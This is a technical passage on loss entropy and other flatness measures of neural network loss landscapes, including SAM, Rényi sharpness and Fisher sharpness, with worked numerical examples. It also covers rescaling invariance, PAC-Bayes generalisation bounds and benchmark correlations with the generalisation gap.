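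They recommend averaging the largest share of the total held by any one copy over repeated samples, and accepting the estimate only if this average is below a threshold such as 0.01. In the 100-direction example with 10,000 copies, one copy usually holds more than half the total, so the test correctly rejects the estimate. The million-weight bowl passes with 1,000 copies, and its log Z is accurate. The test can still accept a wrong estimate if a tiny region of very low loss holds half the probability of q and no copy lands in it.

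The most direct check is to run the whole procedure on a problem with a known answer, by replacing the network's loss with ½ Σ λᵢaᵢ² and comparing the result with the closed form. The temperature, σ, K and the number of weights should stay the same, since settings that fail with a million weights will pass with 100. The eigenvalues should resemble the network's own, such as a few hundred large ones from a Lanczos run and the rest close to zero. A procedure that fails this check won't work on the real network. If it passes and the sweep over K has levelled off, a remaining difference between the network's result and the closed form suggests that the curvature changes with distance from the trained weights.

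## Comparing loss entropy with other measures of flatness

Most measures of flatness are functions of the Hessian's eigenvalues, or become so when the loss is quadratic. The eigenvalues are therefore enough to compare these measures with loss entropy. The measures often rank the same networks differently because each summarises the eigenvalues differently.

### What each measure responds to

The simplest summaries are the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian. Local energy is the average loss increase under random noise, with no reweighting. The worst-case loss rise is the largest ΔL(ε) among all perturbations of length at most ρ. It comes from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that Foret and colleagues proposed in 2020. A variant, adaptive SAM (ASAM), divides each weight's change by the size of the weight before measuring length, so larger weights can move further.

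*Flatness After All?* (2025) proposes measuring flatness by the soft rank, the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + c) over i for a chosen cut-off c. When c = T/σ², half the soft rank equals ⟨ΔL⟩/T, the effective number of directions.

The table gives each measure for a quadratic loss at its minimum. D is the diagonal matrix of weight sizes, and Hα is the Rényi entropy, which has its own section below.

| Measure | Formula | Responds mainly to |
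|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | λ_max | The sharpest direction |
| Trace | Σ λᵢ | Total curvature |
| Worst-case rise (SAM) | ½ρ²λ_max | The sharpest direction |
| Weight-scaled worst case (ASAM) | ½ρ² × largest eigenvalue of DHD | The sharpest direction relative to weight size |
| Local energy | ½σ² Σ λᵢ | Total curvature |
| Log-determinant | Σ log λᵢ over curved directions | Ratios between curvatures, however small |
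| Loss entropy, sign reversed | ½ Σ log(1 + σ²λᵢ/T) | The number of directions above the cut-off T/σ², and the log of their curvature |
| Soft rank | Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + c) | The number of directions above the cut-off c |
| Rényi sharpness | −Hα(H) | How unevenly the curvature is spread |

Three networks with 1,000 weights each show how much the measures differ. The first has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0 in all others. The second has a curvature of 0.1 in every direction, and the third has a curvature of 1 in every direction. The settings σ, T, ρ and c are all 1. Every weight has size 0.1, which affects only ASAM.

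| Measure | One sharp direction | Even and gentle | Even and steep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Trace | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| SAM | 50 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| ASAM | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| Local energy | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Log-determinant | 4.6 | −2,303 | 0 |
| Loss entropy, sign reversed | 2.3 | 47.7 | 346.6 |
| Soft rank | 0.99 | 90.9 | 500 |
| Rényi sharpness | 0 | −6.9 | −6.9 |

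The network with one sharp direction is the sharpest of the three according to the largest eigenvalue, SAM, ASAM, the log-determinant and Rényi sharpness, but by far the flattest according to loss entropy and soft rank. The trace and local energy don't distinguish it from the gentle network, and neither does loss entropy at a high enough temperature, where loss entropy reduces to the trace. Rényi sharpness doesn't distinguish the gentle network from the steep one, although the steep one's curvature is ten times higher in every direction.

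### Worst-case measures reverse the weighting

Loss entropy weights perturbations by exp(−ΔL/T), which favours the copies that suffer least. SAM-type measures correspond to the opposite weighting, exp(+ΔL/T), as T falls to zero. We can see this by comparing two kinds of average loss increase:

−T log(mean of exp(−ΔL/T)) and T log(mean of exp(+ΔL/T))

The first is −T log Z. For the four copies whose losses rise by 0, 1, 2 and 4, the two averages are as follows.

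| Temperature T | Favouring low loss | Favouring high loss |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 3.65 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 4 |

At high temperature, both approach the average increase in loss, which is local energy. As the temperature T falls, the first approaches the smallest increase and the second approaches the largest, which is the SAM score when the perturbations fill a ball.

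With the positive sign, the second average can be infinite for Gaussian perturbations, because they have no maximum length. For a quadratic loss it is −(T/2) Σ log(1 − σ²λᵢ/T), which is finite only when T exceeds σ²λ_max. In the bowl with curvatures 3 and 1 and σ = 1, the average is 3.35 at T = 4, against a local energy of 2, and it is infinite at T = 3. Worst-case measures therefore restrict the perturbations to a ball. Zhang, Sun and Liu's training method, Tilted SAM, works at a temperature above zero. It samples noise in several directions and penalises the sum of the exponentials of the perturbed losses.

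Searching a whole ball is impractical with millions of weights, so SAM takes a single step of length ρ up the gradient g. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) shows that the gradient at the end of this step is exactly g + ρH̄g/‖g‖, where H̄ is the Hessian averaged along the step. Curvature therefore enters only through the direction of the gradient. On a quadratic loss, the gradient leans towards the sharp axes. If we start 0.1 away from the minimum along both axes of the same bowl, the curvature along the gradient is 2.8, close to the maximum of 3. At an exact minimum the gradient is zero, so there is no direction to step in. A SAM score computed this way therefore also depends on how far from the minimum training stopped.

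### Rényi sharpness

Rényi sharpness is an entropy of the Hessian's eigenvalues, whereas loss entropy is an entropy of perturbations. Zhang, Sun and Liu take the Hessian of a single layer's weights and divide each eigenvalue by the trace, so that the results add up to one like probabilities. The Rényi entropy of order α is

Hα(H) = 1/(1 − α) · log Σ (λᵢ/tr(H))^α

for any positive α other than 1. As α approaches 1 this becomes the ordinary entropy. Rényi sharpness is −Hα(H), so it is highest when one eigenvalue holds all the curvature and lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal.

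A lower order α gives small eigenvalues more weight. For eigenvalues of 97, 1, 1 and 1, the entropy is 0.50 at α = 0.5 but only 0.09 at α = 1.5. For four equal eigenvalues, it is 1.386 at every order. Zhang, Sun and Liu recommend α = 0.5 when a layer has a middle group of eigenvalues well below the largest ones but clearly above zero, and α = 1.5 when it has only a few large eigenvalues and many near zero. The recommended order performed best in 1,451 of 1,630 cases.

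#### Why the spread might matter

Their argument starts from the difference between training data and unseen data. Suppose a layer with weight matrix W receives the signal h from the layers before it. If the signal changes from h to h + ρAh, for some matrix A, the layer's output is the same as if its weights had changed from W to W + ρWA. A shift in the data therefore acts like a perturbation of that layer's weights, in proportion to their size. When the curvature is even, no direction raises the loss especially fast, so a small shift raises it only a little.

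They add that the common measures are each incomplete. The largest eigenvalue does not reflect the many medium-sized ones. The trace mostly depends on those, so it is a poor guide to the largest. They also reject the variance of the eigenvalues, because the huge number of near-zero values would dominate it.

The weak point of this argument is the division by the trace. If every eigenvalue becomes 100 times larger, a given shift in the weights raises the loss 100 times as much, but Rényi sharpness stays the same. Zhang, Sun and Liu reply that a change of coordinates can set the trace to any value without altering the proportions between eigenvalues, so only the proportions are intrinsic. But if any linear change of coordinates is allowed, the proportions are not intrinsic either, because w = H^(−1/2)θ turns every eigenvalue into 1 at any minimum with positive curvature in every direction.

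#### The link to loss entropy

Rényi sharpness of order 2 is closely related to the simple sampling procedure for loss entropy. When Gaussian noise perturbs a quadratic loss, the loss increases have mean ½σ² tr(H) and variance ½σ⁴ tr(H²). Rényi sharpness of order 2 is log(tr(H²)/tr(H)²), which is the logarithm of the ratio of the variance to twice the squared mean. At high temperature, KL(q‖p) is the variance divided by 2T², so if T equals the mean loss increase, Rényi sharpness of order 2 is approximately log KL(q‖p). The approximation is close as long as no single eigenvalue accounts for a large share of the trace.

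Rényi sharpness of order 2 is therefore nearly the same as the entropy of the sampled shares, with a temperature that rises and falls with the damage. Ignoring the damage that all copies share is a fault in a measure of flatness, but Zhang, Sun and Liu's hypothesis implies that doing so helps predict generalisation.

#### The two bounds

Zhang, Sun and Liu prove two generalisation bounds, which are ceilings on the loss on unseen data that hold with high probability over the choice of training set. The second is the more direct. For a layer with m weights and a training set of n examples, it states that, up to a small error term,

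loss on unseen data ≤ L(w) + mr²/(2(m + 2)) + √[(C + log(2√n/δ) − ½Hα(H)) / (2(n − 1))]

where r sets the size of a region around the trained weights, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and C is a positive constant. A more even spectrum has a higher Hα and so lowers the ceiling.

But the effect is very small. Hα lies between 0 and log m. The largest layers of the paper's ResNets have about 2.4 million weights, for which log m is 14.7. With 50,000 training examples, going from the least to the most even spectrum lowers the upper bound by at most 0.009. By comparison, the gap between test and training loss in the paper's first experiment varied from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 across networks.

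The first bound concerns networks drawn from a distribution around the minimum with density proportional to exp(−ΔL), which is a Gibbs distribution at T = 1. Rényi entropy enters this bound only through the factor exp(−Hα/m). For the smallest layer of the CIFAR ResNets, with 1,728 weights, this factor stays between 0.996 and 1, and it is even closer to 1 in larger layers. The bounds have the right sign, but they vary too little with entropy to explain the correlations in the experiments.

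#### Reported correlations

To test the measure, Zhang, Sun and Liu trained about 30 networks for each of six tasks, varying the optimiser, step size, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They computed Kendall's rank correlation between each measure and the loss gap, which is the share of pairs of networks that the two quantities put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A useful measure of sharpness should have a clearly positive correlation with the loss gap. The table gives the versions of SAM and ASAM that use ordinary Euclidean length.

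| Network and data | Rényi, single layers | Rényi, whole network | Trace | Log-determinant | SAM | ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.59 to 0.78 | 0.48 | −0.05 | −0.21 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 0.63 to 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.01 | −0.30 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.45 to 0.79 | 0.68 | −0.65 | −0.20 | 0.17 | −0.41 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 0.51 to 0.89 | 0.78 | −0.54 | −0.31 | −0.40 | −0.32 |
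| ResNet34, CIFAR-100 | 0.62 to 0.92 | 0.79 | −0.32 | −0.53 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| ResNet18, TinyImageNet | 0.63 to 0.86 | 0.83 | −0.76 | −0.61 | −0.06 | 0.07 |

Rényi sharpness had a positive correlation in every layer of every network. The paper reports that the correlation was also positive for the final layers in two larger pools, 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet and 72 fine-tuned versions of the image model CLIP.

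Some of this advantage comes from tuning. The single-layer and whole-network figures use whichever order α gave the highest correlation, from a grid between 0.0001 and 3. The radii for SAM and ASAM were chosen the same way from 13 values, but the trace and log-determinant have no parameter to tune. Averaged over layers, α = 0.5 and α = 1.5 did consistently well across tasks, so tuning probably explains only a small part of the difference.

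The trace and log-determinant columns matter most for loss entropy because these measures are its high- and low-temperature forms, respectively. Almost all their correlations are negative, so networks with more curvature tended to have smaller gaps. If the same holds between the two extremes, loss entropy would have ranked most of these networks in the wrong order. The low-temperature evidence is weaker because the log-determinant depends heavily on near-zero eigenvalues, which 15 rounds of the Lanczos algorithm resolve poorly.

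The training loss may explain the negative correlations. Jules and colleagues found that, with the cross-entropy loss, curvature falls roughly in proportion to the loss, so a network that fits its training data very closely has low curvature. Such a network often also has a large loss gap, because it is overconfident on unseen data. Dividing by the trace removes this effect. Rényi sharpness could still track the training loss indirectly, since the loss of a closely fitted network depends on only a few difficult examples, which would concentrate the curvature in a few directions. The paper does not include the training loss among its rival measures, so it does not rule this out.

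Zhang, Sun and Liu also turned Rényi sharpness into a training method, RSAM. On CIFAR-100 with a 56-layer ResNet, it reached 75.71% test accuracy, against 75.20% for ASAM, 74.86% for SAM and 72.60% for ordinary training. These results are weak evidence about Rényi sharpness itself, because for orders above 1, which all the experiments used, the step derived for RSAM differs from SAM's only in length. They also tuned RSAM separately for each network, but used one radius per dataset for SAM.

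### Rescaling a network without changing it

Many networks use rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we multiply the weights leading into such a unit by 10, its output becomes ten times larger, and dividing the weights leading out of it by 10 cancels the change. The network still computes the same function, so it generalises equally well. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this fact to show that most measures of flatness can take very different values for the same function.

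The smallest example has one weight into a unit and one weight out of it, with the loss L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Every point with w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum and computes the same function, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The Hessian at such a point has eigenvalues w₁² + w₂² and 0, so the nonzero curvature is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). With σ = T = 1, the quadratic formula gives a loss entropy of −½ log 3 = −0.55 at (1, 1) and −½ log 101.01 = −2.31 at (10, 0.1). Integrating over the true loss gives nearly the same values of log Z, −0.575 and −2.30, so the quadratic approximation doesn't cause the difference between the two points.

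| Measure (σ = T = ρ = c = 1) | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue and trace | 2 | 100 |
| SAM and local energy | 1 | 50 |
| Log-determinant | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| Loss entropy, sign reversed | 0.55 | 2.31 |
| Soft rank | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Rényi sharpness | 0 | 0 |
| ASAM | 1 | 1 |
| Loss entropy with noise scaled to each weight, sign reversed | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The logarithm in loss entropy softens the effect of rescaling but doesn't remove it. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling the layers of a deep network can push almost all the non-zero eigenvalues above any chosen value. The number of exceptions is at most the number of weights in the smallest layer. Since loss entropy adds up a contribution from each eigenvalue, rescaling can make it as low as one likes.

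The problem with volume is that it can be infinite. In the example, the region where the loss stays below a small tolerance τ is a strip around the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Its width in the w₂ direction is 2√(2τ)/w₁, and adding this up over all values of w₁ gives an infinite area. Dinh and colleagues proved that the volume is also infinite for any network with one hidden layer of rectified units, so by volume all minima are equally flat. Loss entropy avoids infinite volumes because the Gaussian p confines the perturbations to a neighbourhood of size σ. But the Gaussian also has a fixed width along each weight, which makes loss entropy depend on the scaling.

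Worst-case measures fail if we shrink the first layer until its length equals the radius ρ, because the ball around the network then includes a copy whose first layer is zero. That copy gives the same output for every input, so for a classifier with ten equally common classes, its loss is at least log 10, or 2.3. On the scale that Keskar and colleagues used, any network with a near-zero training loss would then score at least 230. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem for the version of Keskar's score that searches only a random subset of directions.

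Rényi sharpness passes the test in the table partly because a single non-zero eigenvalue always has zero entropy. Scaling a whole layer multiplies all of that layer's eigenvalues by the same factor, which cancels when they are divided by the trace. Scaling one unit within a layer multiplies only some of the eigenvalues, so the factor does not cancel. With two copies of the example side by side and both pairs of weights at (1, 1), the first layer has two eigenvalues of 1 and an entropy of 0.69. Moving one pair to (10, 0.1) changes these eigenvalues to 0.01 and 1 and lowers the entropy to 0.06, although the function does not change.

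#### How much this matters in practice

Training may not reach the points that Dinh and colleagues constructed. In the example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so a run that starts from two small weights of similar size ends near (1, 1). Weight decay also favours (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the two solutions closest to the origin. Networks trained with the same recipe are therefore likely to have similar scalings, so comparing their loss entropies is reasonable.

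Comparing networks trained with different recipes is riskier. Balsubramani found that rescaling a network's weights without changing the function it computes changed the usual Hessian statistics by as much as they differed between networks trained with different optimisers.

The dependence on scale is sometimes correct. If a chip adds the same amount of noise to every weight, the network at (10, 0.1) is more fragile than the one at (1, 1), because its second weight is smaller than the noise. Loss entropy with a fixed σ describes that situation accurately. The objection applies when loss entropy is used to predict generalisation, which depends only on the function the network computes.

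### Does local entropy solve the problem?

In their review of the statistical physics of deep learning, Huang and Deng raise the rescaling problem and write that a physical interpretation "resolves this ambiguity" by introducing local entropy. They then describe how training favours dense regions of good solutions, but the passage contains no proof that local entropy stays the same under rescaling. The example above shows that it can change, at least for a Gaussian of fixed width.

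The claim is more plausible for the models in which physicists first developed local entropy. Those networks either had discrete weights or consisted of a single unit whose weight vector had a fixed length, so their weights could not be rescaled. Extending the claim to ordinary deep networks needs an argument.

Balsubramani states that the relative entropy KL(q‖p) stays the same under a change of coordinates if the reference distribution p is transformed along with q. The expression log det(I + σ²H/T), which is −2 times the loss entropy of a quadratic loss, does change. Dinh and colleagues had already suspected that this problem arose because the older arguments for flat minima relied on relative entropy and then replaced it with flatness, which depends on the coordinates.

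In the example, multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 turns a Gaussian with standard deviations (1, 1) into one with standard deviations (10, 0.1). With this second Gaussian, loss entropy at the weights (10, 0.1) is −0.55, the same as at (1, 1) with the first. Scaling the noise to each weight produces the second Gaussian automatically. ASAM passes the test because it also scales its perturbations to each weight, unlike SAM, which fails it.

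The centre of the reference distribution also matters. Balsubramani uses a Gaussian centred on zero, as Bayesian methods usually do, and derives a free energy that contains the same sum of logarithms plus a penalty of T‖w‖²/(2σ²). With σ = T = 1, the two terms sum to 1.55 at (1, 1) and 52.3 at (10, 0.1), so the penalty makes the discrepancy much larger. Transforming the Gaussian brings the second total back to 1.55.

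Balsubramani also measured the effect on a trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier. He multiplied 32 parameters of its normalisation layers by 4 and divided the 2,304 weights that follow them by 4, which leaves the function unchanged. In theory this shifts the log-determinant of the full Hessian by about 6,300 nats. In practice only the largest eigenvalues can be computed, and the log-determinant over the top 32, 128 and 512 moved by 22, 56 and 182 nats respectively. These shifts are 15 to 31 times larger than a proportional share of the full shift, partly because the rescaling changes which eigenvalues are among the largest. Loss entropy should move less, because it has a 1 inside the logarithm that limits the contribution of flat directions. Still, it would be sensible to rescale a network this way and recompute loss entropy before trusting small differences between networks.

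### Measures that survive rescaling

Scaling the noise to each weight is the remedy that takes the least computation, and it handles the rescaling of single units as well as whole layers. Scaling it to the typical weight in each layer, as Ji and colleagues do, handles only the rescaling of whole layers. Other changes of coordinates can also alter the curvature. For example, weight normalisation writes a unit's weights as s·v/‖v‖, where s sets their length. Multiplying v by a positive constant doesn't change the network, but Dinh and colleagues point out that it can make the curvature with respect to v arbitrarily large or small. Noise scaled to v cancels this effect, but another parametrisation could always defeat either kind of scaling.

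Minimum sharpness is the smallest Hessian trace that any rescaling of the layers can reach. In the example, the trace is w₁² + w₂² with w₁w₂ = 1, so its minimum is 2 wherever we start. For a network with K layers whose Hessians have traces t₁, …, t_K, multiplying layer k by s_k divides its trace by s_k². The smallest possible total is K·(t₁t₂…t_K)^(1/K), which we can compute without a search. We can do the same for loss entropy by taking its highest value over all rescalings. This value has no simple formula, but finding it requires a search over only K − 1 numbers.

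A third group of measures replaces distance in weight space with the change in the network's predictions, which the Fisher information matrix G describes. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as tr(G⁻¹H). At a minimum, a smooth, invertible change of coordinates multiplies G and H by the same factors, which cancel, so the result depends only on the function the network computes. Ahmed and colleagues credit Jang and colleagues (2022) with an earlier measure of this kind, information-geometric sharpness, which Jang and colleagues also used as a penalty during training.

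The formula needs G to have an inverse, but Dinh and colleagues note that it has none in rectified networks. Moving along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 leaves the predictions unchanged, so G is zero in that direction. The redundancy that causes the rescaling problem therefore also prevents G from being inverted. In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues use only the diagonal entries of G and add a small constant to each. This gives a finite number but makes the invariance approximate. With a constant of 0.01, the example gives 1.98 at (1, 1) and 1.50 at (10, 0.1).

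Another problem is that tr(G⁻¹H) is close to the number of weights, whatever the shape of the landscape, when G and H are nearly equal. This happens when a network fits its data well and has realistic confidence in its predictions. Balsubramani makes a similar observation about Fisher SAM, a version of SAM that measures distance with G. When G equals H, Fisher SAM's step raises a nearly quadratic loss by an amount that, to first order, depends only on how far the loss is above its minimum. Even so, Ahmed and colleagues report that their measure tracked generalisation on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks better than the ordinary trace did.

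Balsubramani tested the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs instead of its weights, averaged over the inputs. For a two-class classifier that gives one class a probability of 0.9, this curvature is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Rescaling cannot change it, since it depends only on the predictions. On ResNet-20, its correlation with the generalisation gap had the expected sign at a batch size of 32 and the opposite sign at 8,192, where the networks were still far from fitting their training data. Because it leaves out the weights, the measure also can't show how much rounding or hardware noise would damage the network.

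## Testing whether loss entropy predicts generalisation

Theory gives one good reason to expect loss entropy to predict performance on unseen data, the PAC-Bayes bound. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) It puts a ceiling on the average test error of a network whose weights come from a random draw. David McAllester proved an early version in 1999, and *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) derives a slightly tighter one. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

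⟨test error⟩ ≤ ⟨training error⟩ + √[(KL(q‖p) + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

The averages are over networks whose weights are drawn from a distribution q, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The reference distribution p is also over weights, and we must fix it before seeing any training data. We may choose q after training, because the inequality holds for every q at once. The error has to lie between 0 and 1, as the fraction of misclassified examples does.

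The relative entropy KL(q‖p) measures how much the training data have narrowed down the weights. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the test error can exceed the training error by at most 0.033 if the relative entropy is 100 nats, and by at most 0.10 if it is 1,000 nats. Above about 100,000 nats, this limit is greater than 1 and therefore uninformative, since an error rate can't exceed 1.

### Why the Gibbs distribution appears

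The bound trades training error against relative entropy, and so does the free energy, which the Gibbs distribution minimises. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out this match. The proof that the Gibbs distribution is the minimum takes one line. By the definition of the Gibbs distribution q, any other distribution q′ satisfies

⟨ΔL⟩ + T·KL(q′‖p) = −T log Z + T·KL(q′‖q)

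where the average is under q′. The last term is never negative and vanishes only when q′ = q.

The bound's square root can be rewritten in terms of a temperature T. If K is KL(q‖p) + log(2√n/δ), then √(K/(2n)) is the minimum of TK + 1/(8nT) over T, reached at T = 1/√(8nK). The distribution q that minimises the bound is therefore a Gibbs distribution. With 50,000 examples, its temperature is 0.00016 if K is 100 and 0.000022 if K is 5,000, which is roughly the range between the temperature Lau and colleagues use and that of the Bayesian posterior.

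*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives a version in which we fix T in advance. If we put the Gibbs distribution into it, the ceiling becomes

⟨test loss⟩ ≤ L(w) − T log Z + T log(1/δ) + 1/(8nT)

for a loss between 0 and 1. Here flatness enters through local entropy, log Z. Loss entropy inherits the argument only where the two agree, as they do at the minimum of a quadratic loss. The entropy of the sampled shares, which estimates −KL(q‖p), corresponds to only one of the two terms in the bound.

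### The reference distribution cannot follow the data

However, the bound does not apply here, because loss entropy centres p at the trained weights, which depend on the training data.

Random labels show that the gap is serious. A large enough network can perfectly fit training images randomly labelled with ten classes, but its test error will be 90% because the labels are random. The definition of loss entropy allows that network to lie in a flat region. If it lay in one, the formula with p around the trained weights would put a ceiling of a few per cent on its test error, which is false.

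The usual repair is to put the centre of p at the initial weights w₀, which the data have not influenced. For a loss that rises equally for ε and −ε, this changes the relative entropy to

KL(q‖p₀) = KL(q‖p) + ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²)

where p₀ is the Gaussian around w₀. If training has moved the weights a distance of 10 and σ is 0.1, the extra term is 5,000 nats, which by itself contributes √(5,000/100,000) = 0.22 to the ceiling.

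The earlier example had 100 curved directions with σ²λ/T = 3 in each. With T = 0.0005, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the average damage under q is 0.019 and KL(q‖p) is 31.8 nats. The formula then bounds the test error at 0.039 above L(w) when p is centred on the trained weights, and at 0.243 above it with p₀. A completely flat network at the same distance from w₀ would get 0.224, so curvature accounts for less than a tenth of the 0.243.

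A larger σ shrinks the distance term but increases the damage. Suppose q is plain Gaussian noise around the trained weights, with no reweighting, and write D for ‖w − w₀‖. Ignoring the small δ term, the ceiling on the gap is

½σ² tr(H) + D/(2σ√n)

and the best choice of σ brings it down to 1.5·tr(H)^(1/3)·(D/(2√n))^(2/3). For D = 10, n = 50,000 and a trace of 22.4, the best σ is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.34. Halving the trace lowers it to 0.27, and halving the distance lowers it to 0.21. Distance therefore counts for more than curvature. (Strictly, σ also has to be fixed in advance, but trying 100 values of it adds only log 100, or 4.6 nats.)

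Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, reached the same conclusion with a Gaussian centred at zero, which makes the extra term ‖w‖²/(2σ²). They argued that sharpness controls only one of the two terms in the bound and must be considered together with the norm of the weights. Their experiments support this. They trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with either true or random labels. The networks trained on random labels, which generalise worse, had higher worst-case sharpness on the larger subsets but lower worst-case sharpness on the smaller ones.

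In another experiment they trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones. Every network fitted the correctly labelled images perfectly, but the test error rose with the number of random labels. Sharpness tracked this rise poorly. Among networks with the same average loss increase under noise, those that generalised worse had larger norms. On handwritten digits, generalisation kept improving as networks grew beyond 128 hidden units, and neither the norms alone nor the norms combined with sharpness accounted for this.

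Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, compared their training objective, derived from the PAC-Bayes bound, with that of Entropy-SGD. Both favour large regions of good solutions, but theirs also favours regions near the initial weights. They thought high local entropy might lead to generalisation for networks drawn from the local Gibbs distribution. This is weaker than claiming that the trained network itself generalises.

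The choice of p can also depend on data if those data are separate from the examples in the bound, or if the bound includes a penalty for the dependence. Entropy-SGD in effect uses the training set to choose the centre of p, and Dziugaite and Roy later proposed making this valid with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the outcome.

Without such a device, the ceiling can be useless. Balsubramani worked out the case where q is a Gaussian whose width along each direction depends only on the curvature there, and p is a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. The relative entropy is then at least (N/2) log(A/G), where A is the arithmetic mean and G the geometric mean of the inverse curvatures. With 1.47 million weights and 50,000 examples, the ceiling is below 1 only if A/G is below 1.15. If half the directions had a curvature of 1 and the other half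 a curvature of 10, A/G would be 1.74 and the relative entropy at least 400,000 nats. The Gibbs distribution behind loss entropy avoids this particular increase in relative entropy because it keeps the width σ in flat directions, but the distance from w₀ still adds to it.

### What a fair test needs

No valid bound makes flatness alone sufficient, so whether loss entropy predicts generalisation is an empirical question. Training for flatness and checking whether test error falls gives results that are hard to interpret, as *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) explains. Adding a measure to the training objective can make optimisation harder, and ordinary training may already favour low values of the measure, so a null result is only weak evidence that the measure is unrelated to generalisation.

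The alternative is to train many networks, compute the measure for each, and check whether it ranks them in the same order as their generalisation gaps. A fair test of loss entropy would go as follows.

1. Train a network for every combination of several settings, such as step size, batch size, weight decay, dropout, width and depth, with more than one random seed for each.
2. Stop each run when it reaches the same training loss.
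3. Compute loss entropy and log Z at values of σ and T chosen on a separate set of networks.
4. Compute Kendall's rank correlation with the generalisation gap inside each group of networks that differ in one setting only, then average over the groups.
5. Report the groups where the ranking fails, as well as the average.
6. Do the same for simple rivals, including the training loss, the norm of the weights, their distance from w₀ and the error on held-out data.

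Step 4 removes a common kind of false success, in which a measure seems to predict generalisation only because it tracks a setting such as depth. Jiang and colleagues imagined a measure that captures a network's depth perfectly and is otherwise random. Deeper networks generalised better in their experiments, so this measure reaches a correlation of 0.362 when all the networks are pooled. The correlation drops to 0.11 when only one setting varies at a time.

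Step 2 matters because the training loss can also predict generalisation. Runs that end after a fixed number of passes fit the data to different degrees, and this difference alone can rank them by generalisation. Jules and colleagues found that curvature also falls with the training loss, so a flatness measure may reflect only how long training ran.

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, minimising the cross-entropy loss drives its weights towards infinity. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that the final norm of the weights then mostly reflects when training stopped. Loss entropy at a fixed σ changes when the weights are rescaled, so the comparison should cover only networks of similar norm unless the noise is scaled to the weights.

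### The first large benchmark

Jiang and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind. Later benchmarks still follow its design, though it is now seven years old and its networks are small. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each. They stopped training at a cross-entropy loss of 0.01, and over 95% of the networks classified more than 99% of their training images correctly. They left out data augmentation because networks trained with it fit the data less closely and generalise better, so the training loss would again have predicted generalisation. Five repetitions and a second dataset of house numbers brought the total above 10,000 networks.

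Loss entropy is computed by fixing the size of the noise and measuring its effect on the loss. For their flatness measures, Jiang and colleagues instead set a training error of 10% and measured how large a perturbation the network could tolerate before reaching it. The table gives Kendall's correlation with the generalisation gap for some of their 40 measures. The last row is a benchmark, the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02.

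| Measure | All networks pooled | One setting at a time | Only dropout varies | Only step size varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case perturbation, scaled to weights | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.148 | 0.762 |
| Worst-case perturbation with weight norm | 0.400 | 0.398 | −0.359 | 0.716 |
| Random perturbation, scaled to weights | 0.365 | 0.315 | −0.215 | 0.505 |
| Random perturbation with weight norm | 0.293 | 0.360 | −0.076 | 0.705 |
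| Norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | −0.516 | 0.174 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | −0.833 | −0.718 |
| Training loss | 0.149 | 0.147 | −0.402 | 0.140 |
| True gap plus noise | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.657 | 0.536 |

Flatness predicted the generalisation gap well. When one setting varied at a time, the weight-scaled worst-case measure even scored higher than the noisy copy of the true gap. The random versions, which are closer to loss entropy, scored lower. For dropout, most of the flatness measures ranked the networks in the wrong order more often than not. Even under the strict stopping rule, the tiny remaining differences in training loss had a correlation of about 0.15 with the gap.

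The proof needs a penalty on distance from the initial weights, but the table shows that the networks that had moved furthest usually had the smallest gaps. A larger step size and more dropout both seem to move the weights further and improve generalisation, which would produce this pattern. The distance term in the repaired bound therefore predicts the wrong trend for these networks. Flatness predicts the gap well but is not enough for a proof.

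Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that an average over groups can hide failures. They proposed counting how often a measure misorders two networks, separately for each change of setting, and judging the measure by its bad cases. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) applied this to medical images. Flatness measures were among the most robust there, along with path-norm measures, and the weight-scaled PAC-Bayes versions had the best overall correlation with generalisation. But many measures had a worst case of 1, meaning they ranked the networks wrongly every time for at least one change of setting.

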